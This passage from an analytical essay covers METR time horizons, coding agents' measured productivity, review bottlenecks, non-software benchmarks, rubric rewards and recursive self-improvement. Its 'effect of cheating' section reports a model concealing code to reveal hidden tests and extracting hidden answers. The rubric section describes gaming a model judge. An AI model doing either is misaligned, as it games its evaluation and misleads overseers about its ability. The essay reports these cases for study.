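log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β × log₂(t)
```

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the model's overall ability and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1.

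The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimates of that model's time horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes about 3.4 doublings, over which the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so β is about 0.4 and each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a third. On this curve, Opus 4.5 would finish about 60% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and 40% of tasks twice as long. Despite its horizon of nearly five hours, it would fail more than a quarter of the tasks that take a person one hour.

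### The series since GPT-4

Most of the figures in this table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR revised its task set in January 2026, so the figures don't all come from the same version.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
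| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about every seven months in METR's original data, which ran from 2019 to 2025. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 it grew faster, increasing 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months.

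The recent values are very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). GPT-5's value six months earlier was three hours, so the low end implies a doubling time of about seven months, no faster than the original trend, and the high end implies about six weeks. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she already thought her software forecasts were too conservative, though she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

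Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which makes the upper end of its range hard to measure. To find that limit, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it has few long ones. METR (2026) narrowed the intervals by adding tasks in version 1.1. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others would take.

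METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. The same article gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart.

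### The effect of cheating

A time horizon also depends on what METR counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR warns that the model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and treats such attempts, and that the prompts in its harness can affect the cheating rate. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication.

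An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which four succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and three fail. With the β of 0.4 from above:

| Treatment of the three cheating attempts | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 8 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 26 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 68 hours |

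No way of counting the attempts in which the model cheated is clearly right. Counting them as successes rewards cheating, but counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Software engineers would care about the difference, because a model that cheats on a third of its long jobs creates work for whoever has to catch it.

### Criticisms of the measure

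Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth in METR's chart but question whether equal proportional gains in task length are equally hard to achieve. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They refitted the data for 26 models without this assumption, and their version predicted held-out results better. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the easier range, but later progress doesn't, so the criticism weakens the early part of the trend more than the recent part that people argue about.

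The human completion times are another weak point, because METR treats each one as exact, even where it rests on a few attempts or a guess. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation in a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

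METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for those failures raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

In every variation, though, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. This is expected because multiplying all the task times by the same factor multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, which doesn't change how fast horizons double. The doubling time could be wrong if the error grows with task length, for example because METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

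Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, complains that people share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large part of knowledge workers, although it covers only software tasks. Lee adds that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a real workplace, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

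### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Since September 2026, it has been possible to compare the benchmark with the work people give agents at AI companies. In its November report, OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

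The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. This table combines OpenAI's examples with two from a Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
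| Writing code for inference and serving models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Agents do worst at writing software, which is odd given that software development leads in automation. This may be partly because writing code for a server usually takes longer than answering a question. The code also has to fit into a large system that many other people are changing. Whatever the cause, the figures are a reason not to treat "coding" as one skill that models have or lack.

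OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The rise understates the agents' progress if staff now delegate harder work, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. OpenAI's September figures also counted some tasks as successful that agents had not finished on their own. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

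An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, to a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers are hypothetical and come from employees of a company that sells coding agents, but even if they greatly overstate the agents' value, that value would still be large.

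Google published a similar chart of its internal work, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini Argon model. Using both companies' data, Naam estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

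Naam then compares these real task lengths with those the benchmarks would suggest. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five points on that index. Extrapolating from this, Naam finds that the benchmarks overstate real task lengths by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates them by a factor of more than 100.

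The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. Naam's ratios imply benchmark horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's agents and 6 hours for Google's, neither of which METR measured. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart Naam uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. An error of five points on the index would also double or halve his ratios.

The choice of 80% also matters. METR's formula can turn OpenAI's two success rates for each month into a rough curve, if the typical task length in each time band is taken to be the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

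| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is crude, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. By this rough estimate, the 80% horizon hardly moved, which agrees with Naam's claim that real-world progress has been much slower than the forecasts. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is not far from METR's trend. OpenAI's agents seem to have got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. That is fast progress for people who care about what agents can sometimes do, but very little for people who want to leave them unsupervised.

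### Possible reasons for the gap

The biggest reason may be that METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers rather than experts in the particular field. According to Naam, METR estimated that such an expert could be up to ten times as fast. For the shop's bug report, a good programmer who has never seen the code might need two hours to find the order check, understand it and fix it, so the repair would count as a two-hour task on METR's scale. The developer who wrote the check might need twelve minutes.

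If the full factor of ten applied, other causes would have to explain only a three- or fourfold gap. This is close to Redwood Research's rough estimate that time horizons are two or three times shorter on AI companies' ordinary internal tasks than on METR's tasks, but the match may be a coincidence because Redwood's estimate is for 50% success.

Vague requests probably explain some of what is left. A benchmark task has to contain everything needed to solve it for the score to be meaningful, but a researcher who asks an agent to "clean up the evaluation code" may have a specific result in mind and reject anything else. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove some of this effect, but nobody knows exactly how many requests were too vague to fulfil.

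Agents get a selected set of tasks both in benchmarks and at work. As Naam points out, benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to score them. At work, people choose what to delegate, and they may keep quick jobs for themselves because explaining them takes longer than doing them. Standards also differ, since METR's scoring program accepts a correct result even if the code is hard to read, whereas a colleague might send it back.

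A company that wants to know how much of its experts' time an agent will save should look at the internal figures, because those experts already know the code. METR's series is better for measuring the rate of progress, because it covers more years and many more models. But a benchmark horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that a company can hand an agent a day and a half of its engineers' work.

### A simple bottleneck calculation

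Even perfect unaided completion of coding tasks wouldn't speed up software development by the same amount, because developers do other things as well. The earlier calculation for Brooks's argument assumed that a tool removes part of the work completely. More generally, if coding takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

```
1 / ( (1 − p) + p / s )
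```

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time:

```
coding twice as fast:      1 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 1.25
coding ten times as fast:  1 / (0.60 + 0.04) = 1.56
coding instant:            1 / 0.60          = 1.67
```

However good the coding agent is, the team can't become more than 1.67 times as fast until other parts of its work speed up too. Most of that gain comes from the first increases in coding speed, so going from coding ten times as fast to coding instantly adds very little.

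Faster coding can also slow down other work. Suppose coding used to take 40% of the time and review took 20%. Coding is now instant, but review takes twice as long because there is more code to read and nobody on the team remembers writing it. The overall speedup is then 1.25 times, compared with 1.67 times if review time had stayed the same.

The limit applies only if people do the other 60% at their old speed. If agents also test, review and deploy the code, *p* is larger than 40% and the limit is higher.

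### Field studies of output

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has the broadest evidence on whether this happens in practice. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, gave Chen and Stratton data from 718 firms for January 2021 to March 2026. The data cover about 300 million events, including saved code changes, completed tasks and calendar entries.

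The firms adopted AI tools at different times. Chen and Stratton compared how each firm's output changed after adoption with how output changed over the same period in firms that hadn't adopted yet or never did. This method, called a staggered difference-in-differences design, gives the right answer only if output in both groups would have changed similarly without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that it would have, because the date of adoption depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take.

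Assistants, which suggest code as a developer types, had small effects. Agents had larger effects, increasing lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

To measure finished output, Chen and Stratton counted completed "issues" in the task-tracking program Jira, which firms close once the code is in use, and "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The issues didn't get bigger either, judging by a model's prediction of how long each would take an engineer.

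Meanwhile, reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Chen and Stratton conclude that review has become the bottleneck. They found no significant change in employment, but their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

According to the bottleneck formula, finished output should rise by about 10% if coding takes 40% of the time and agents make it 1.3 times as fast. The study can't rule out an increase that small, so "no significant increase" is roughly what one would expect even if review were no slower than before. The measurements of review itself are better evidence that it has become a problem.

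A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found larger effects, with the same pattern. MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Narayanan and Kapoor appear to cite the same study when they report eight times as many lines of code and 30% more releases. The 180% increase (2.8 times as much) and the eightfold increase probably measure different things. For example, a developer who makes 2.8 times as many changes, each nearly three times as long, ends up with eight times as many lines.

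Here the formula fits surprisingly well. If coding takes up 36% of the time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, total output rises by 30%. The formula doesn't explain why downloads stayed flat. People may not want the extra releases, or may not have found them yet.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company much more closely. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The company makes software for businesses and puts no limit on what its developers spend on AI tools, so the researchers regard it as closer to a best case than a typical one.

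The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, because early adopters were already far more productive than the others, which would have made a comparison of users with non-users misleading. To account for general trends, it used colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months as a comparison group.

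The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. The announcement changed little. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew with continued use until their output had doubled after roughly nine months. With strict controls for everything else that happened in those months, the estimated gain was 50%, so part of the doubling may have other causes.

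When a company turns a number into a target, employees can find ways to raise it without doing more work. He and his colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. The additional pull requests were larger than before, whereas splitting up the work would have made them smaller, and more of them were new features and bug fixes. Longer working time explained at most a fifth of the increase. Junior and senior developers gained about equally. The age of the code mattered much more than seniority. Gains were large in projects started since 2022, and there were hardly any in the oldest projects.

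The extra work again fell on reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automatic reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without a comment. Developers later had to undo about the same share of changes as before, and fixes after merging also stayed flat. Because there were more changes overall, developers had more of them to undo, but the steady rate suggests that changes were no more likely to contain obvious bugs. It is weaker evidence about code that works but that nobody at the company understands, since the resulting problems can take years to appear.

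The study doesn't measure finished output, and a company can merge twice as many pull requests without its customers noticing any difference.

Changes to public code are also receiving less human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI. Human comments per thousand lines fell, whether or not the pull requests showed signs of AI use. Pull requests with such signs were less likely to get a formal human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This difference disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it probably comes from a few people who submit many pull requests.

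### Earlier trials and newer data

Older studies disagree even about whether AI makes developers faster. He et al. cite experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster, and a study in which 16,223 Microsoft engineers produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Heavier workloads may explain part of that 40% increase, since engineers with more to do have more reason to use AI.

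In METR's 2025 randomised trial, the best-known result against AI, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower on real tasks when they were allowed to use it. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so the trial is stronger evidence about cause and effect than any of the field studies above. However, it tested the tools of early 2025, before most coding agents existed as products. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automatic analysis of agents' session logs, which METR has also explored as a way to estimate how much time agents save.

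*SWE-chat* (2026) is a large collection of logs from developers' sessions with coding agents. Developers install a program that records their sessions and links each one, line by line, to the code they save afterwards, so researchers can tell which lines the agent wrote and which the person wrote. By September 2026 the collection covered more than 700 public projects, with over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about nine tool calls per prompt. Researchers can use this data to measure how much of an agent's work developers throw away or rewrite, which counts of pull requests can't show. The participants are all open-source developers who agreed to be recorded, so they may not resemble programmers at a bank.

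### Agreement between the studies

The three large studies from 2026 all find that developers produce more code with AI, but the increase ranges from 23% more pull requests across the Jellyfish firms to roughly twice as many at the company that He and colleagues studied. Much of this difference probably comes from how heavily people used the tools. Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers hardly use the agent, while the company in He and colleagues' study paid for unlimited use and pushed everyone to use the tools.

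In studies that measured both code and finished output, finished output rose much less than the amount of code. Both studies that looked at review inside companies found it under strain. Together, these findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that writing code was only one part of the work.

People who expect wide automation can reply that this evidence is out of date. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026 and He and colleagues' in April, while OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. The gains at the company with the target were still growing after nine months, so a study that stops soon after adoption will miss most of them. And if review is what limits output, agents may speed that up too, as automatic reviewers had already begun to do at that company.

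A sceptic could reply that faster review is useful only if it still catches mistakes, and that more releases may not be worth much without more downloads. The Jellyfish data could help settle this. If agents are taking over the rest of the work, completed issues and features should start to catch up with pull requests in the firms that have used agents longest.

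## Whether the gains carry over to work without quick checks

Agents have already changed how companies write code. Whether they change other office work as much depends partly on whether training models on checkable tasks also makes them better at work where success is poorly defined, slow to show or a matter of taste.

Progress in a new subject doesn't show whether the gains carry over to work without quick checks. Lee reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in fields from chemistry to law, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. But every question on the exam has a fixed answer, even those about law. In practice, a lawyer who advises a client to settle may never find out whether a trial would have gone better.

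There is reason to expect some of the gains to carry over, because an agent that has learned to keep track of a long job and notice a failed step can use both skills on a tax return. But fixing bugs doesn't teach a model to recognize when a report is too long for its reader.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures of AI ability clearly accelerated around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify, and would like to add benchmarks outside programming and mathematics. Developers also work hardest on whatever they can measure, so progress on benchmarks probably overstates progress on everything else.

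METR has listed ways its tasks differ from real work, and Transformer quotes the list. Automatic scoring makes the tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. No task involves working or competing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource.

### Time horizons outside software

In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) applied the same method to other fields. Time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where a model operates a screen interface designed for people. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use.

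The mathematics result fits the checkability account, but the computer-use result doesn't, because a program can check many of those tasks too. Zhu and Cai describe desktop benchmarks that test whether the computer ends up in the right state, for example with a file in the right folder. In the original study of one of them, OSWorld, the best agent completed less than 12.2% of the tasks and people completed 72.4%. METR attributes the short horizons on computer-use tasks partly to poor perception, and a check is little help to an agent that misreads the screen.

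Those scores are old. Zhu and Cai report that later systems improved substantially, although the systems' developers still acknowledged that they were unreliable and needed human oversight. Computer use shows that a field can lag for reasons unrelated to judgement, and may then catch up once developers fix the specific weakness.

### METR's judgement tasks

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues tests judgement more directly. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the update's tasks, both relevant to automating AI research.

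In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. An evaluation can run without errors and still be worthless, because it measures something nobody needs to know or because models can pass it by a trick. Some of these faults appear only after people have used the evaluation for a while.

METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet the same article says that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements can both be true if the bar marks a competent attempt and "useful" means that METR would want to run the evaluation. The article doesn't define either standard, so this is only the most likely reading.

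Judging more designs would also give a more precise estimate. If METR's staff had judged ten designs and found none useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. If they had found none useful among 50, the limit would be about 6%.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used similar material in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, whose five tasks included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model quickly. That evaluation lasted ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

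Scoring an argument is a good test of judgement because the model can't run anything to check its score. But the scores it is compared against are also judgements, made by human raters. If a model gives a low score to an argument that the raters liked, it may have missed the point, or it may have found a flaw that they overlooked. This uncertainty matters little while models are clearly worse than people, but it will matter a lot if they come close.

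Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The result supports his view, but the improvement in evaluation design within a year suggests that models' judgement is improving.

### Office, freelance and professional work

Benchmarks of other professional work give very different impressions of how good agents are, mostly because they count success differently. Suppose an agent writes ten market reports, and each report meets nine of the client's ten requirements but gets the main sales figure wrong. The agent scores 90% with partial credit and zero if only complete success counts. If judges compare its reports with a human analyst's, it might win half the time because its charts look better and the judges didn't check the sales figure.

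GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, measures which work experts prefer. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their work, and other experts compared the model's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published a month later, measures whether agents can complete whole projects. For each of 240 real freelance projects, human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. APEX-Agents, which the data company Mercor released in January 2026, covers tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. An agent passes a task only if it meets every item in the grading rubric.

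| Benchmark | What counts as success | Best result at launch |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | A program finds the computer in the right final state | Less than 12.2% |
| GDPval | An expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the whole project | 2.5% |
| APEX-Agents | The result meets every item on the rubric | 24.0% |

None of these scores describes current models, but comparing GDPval with the Remote Labor Index is still useful. The best AI came close to professionals on GDPval but was nearly useless on the Remote Labor Index, although the results came out within about a month of each other. Besides the different scoring rules, the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer and included animation, architecture and other work that depends on seeing the result, while GDPval tasks came with the files the model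 needed and required a single deliverable.

GDPval also provides some of the best evidence of progress on work without automatic checks. OpenAI reported that its models' rate of wins and ties rose from 38.8% for GPT-5 to 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, four months after GPT-5's release. OpenAI runs the benchmark and sells the models, and the experts who judge the work in blind comparisons haven't had to rely on it in their jobs. Still, a gain that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only where a program can check their work. The gain may not have come from training on code, because OpenAI could have trained its models directly on office tasks.

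The time a freelance job takes an engineer is an unreliable guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. METR's January note cites SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI made from freelance software jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect how many hours it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and the model's success rate. METR does not explain why in the note. If the pattern is common, nobody can use a time horizon from METR's chart to tell which freelance jobs an agent could do.

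Average scores also don't show how consistent an agent is, which matters to a company that wants to leave customer service to one. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, in which systems that sometimes completed a task were much less reliable when they had to complete it every time. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would succeed eight times in a row only 1.7% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because an agent tends to repeat its successes and its mistakes.

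### Why OpenAI's agents did better at communication

Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. This fits badly with the idea that agents do best at work that can be checked quickly, because a program can test whether infrastructure code runs but not whether a message to a colleague is tactful.

The communication tasks may have been shorter. On METR's curve, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, and OpenAI's figures for October give a similar slope. At that rate, length alone would explain the gap if the infrastructure tasks were about six times as long, say two hours instead of 20 minutes. A data pipeline could plausibly take that much longer than a status update, unless OpenAI compared only tasks of similar length.

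Lower standards for communication could produce the same gap. Many different messages can serve the same purpose, and a reader can ask about anything unclear, but code with one wrong setting may not work at all. Suppose 43% of agents' work of each kind met a strict standard. The communication figure would still be 69% if people also accepted slightly less than half of the inadequate messages. Communication requests may also be easier. Telling the team that a run has finished involves few decisions, and researchers may prefer to write delicate messages themselves.

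Another explanation is that language models were good at writing messages to begin with. They learned from an enormous amount of human prose, and companies trained them on people's ratings of their answers before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became common. This changes the checkability account slightly, because automatic checks may explain how fast a skill improves but not which skill is best at a given moment. If so, infrastructure work should be catching up with communication, though a single comparison of the two rates can't show whether it is.

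This seems the most convincing way to defend the account, but it makes the account less useful for predicting which jobs agents can do today. OpenAI's figures are the opposite of what we would expect if agents were worst at everything a machine can't check.

### Rubrics and model judges

AI companies don't have to wait for skills to carry over. They can try to build a substitute for the test suite in each field. The usual proposal is for a second model to grade each attempt against a rubric. If item i of the rubric has weight wᵢ and the judge gives it a score sᵢ of 1 or 0, the reward is

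```
reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)
```

For a report on why a shop's sales fell, the rubric might give 4 points for correct figures, 3 for considering other causes, 2 for a clear recommendation and 1 for being short. A report that meets every item except the second earns 7 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.7. Because the reward can take many values, a group of attempts at the same report is less likely to all get the same score, which would give the model nothing to learn from.

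The method can work outside coding. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used it to train models on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with doctor-written rubrics, the best version scored up to about 30% higher than models trained on a judge's single overall rating. But HealthBench also uses a model to apply its rubrics, so some of the gain could come from learning to write answers that such models score highly. Ruling that out would require doctors to review the answers or, better still, data on patients' outcomes.

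In the shop report, a model could exploit the rubric by adding a paragraph headed "Other possible causes" that mentions the weather and the economy. This may satisfy the judge even if the model did no real analysis. The Qwen team reduced a similar problem for websites by giving the judge a live browser, but a judge has no comparable way to test a sales report.

This makes METR's philosophical arguments more important than they first appear. If models are worse than people at telling good arguments from bad ones, they may also be poor judges for training other models to argue well. A judge's random errors partly cancel out over thousands of attempts and mostly slow training, but consistent errors are worse because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

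Human judges are far from perfect too. In GDPval, two experts agreed on which result was better about 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with experts about 66% of the time. By that measure, the model grader was nearly as good as another expert. But agreement on ordinary work doesn't show how reliable the grader would be when judging a model trained over thousands of attempts to get high scores from it.

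### Results that would decide between the two views

The cleanest way to test whether the gains carry over would be to train one model further on software tasks alone, then have experts compare legal memos or sales plans it wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Ye and colleagues did the software half of this test with their benchmarks. A large improvement in the memos would support the boldest version of wide automation, in which AI companies don't need a new set of checks for every profession. If the memos didn't improve, wide automation could still happen through rubrics, but it would be slower and more expensive.

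The dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor depends less on how the models improve than on whether people still have to make the important decisions. There would be strong evidence against their view if METR's staff adopted AI-designed evaluations as often as their colleagues' and clients accepted whole projects from agents as often as from freelancers, without anyone correcting the work first. If models instead finished month-long programming tasks while experts kept rejecting their research and plans, that would be hard to reconcile with the expectation that better general models will soon bring other fields up to software's level.

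Either result may take a long time to establish. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost almost $1 million, and someone would still have to decide what counts as a good result. Lee points out that companies also struggle to judge human employees on this kind of work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

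OpenAI could partly answer this question more easily by using records it already has to publish monthly success rates for each kind of work, comparing tasks of the same length. If success rates for analysis and communication rise as quickly as those for infrastructure code, quick checks matter less than the first explanation suggests.

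## Whether automated coding speeds up AI development

Better coding agents could matter most in AI research, because that research produces the next generation of agents. Researchers make a new model largely by writing code and running experiments, so agents that do both could shorten the time between models. They could also shorten the time left for safety tests. Suppose a thorough test takes three months. A company that finishes a model every six months can test each one before the next arrives. If agents cut the gap to two months, the company would be using a model it hadn't finished testing to build the next one.

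The company could wait for the test results, and agents could speed up the tests too. But a company that waits can lose its lead over its rivals, which is one reason some people want the whole industry to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that AI-assisted research could improve its models faster than it can develop safety measures for them.

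### The feedback argument

With a constant speed-up, a company moves faster but doesn't keep accelerating. If agents double the pace of research, progress that used to take 12 months takes 6 months from then on.

With feedback, each better model also speeds up the work on the next one. Against this, researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so further progress takes more work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out which effect wins. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. The outcome depends on an elasticity, ε: the percentage by which the monthly gain in efficiency grows when efficiency itself is 1% higher. They hold the number of researchers and the computing power constant. It follows from their definition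 that

```
time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1 − ε)

ε = 0.8:   12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 months ...   progress slows down
ε = 1.0:   12, 12,   12,   12   months ...   steady exponential growth
ε = 1.2:   12, 10.4, 9.1,  7.9  months ...   progress keeps speeding up
```

Cunningham and colleagues call growth with ε above 1 a self-sustaining acceleration. The times in the last row add up to about 93 months, so the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within eight years. No real company would sustain this, because ε would fall once something ran short.

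In their basic model of the feedback, ε has two parts:

```
ε = a + b × c

a: effect of existing methods on the search for new ones
b: effect of AI capability on that search
c: effect of better methods on AI capability
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. Then ε is 0.8 and progress slows down. If agents become twice as useful to researchers, b rises to 1.6 and ε to 1.2. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a alone is well below 1, so steady growth has taken more and more research effort.

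Even when ε is above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. The whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, because the other step hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, since agents will probably help most with the parts of training that are easy to check.

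Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which creates another loop. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. This loop can speed up progress even if agents never make a discovery, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of any acceleration comes from automated research.

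### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

Anthropic's early evidence about how far it was from that point was poor. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report cited a staff survey that METR considered nearly uninformative, partly because of its sample size and question framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automates it.

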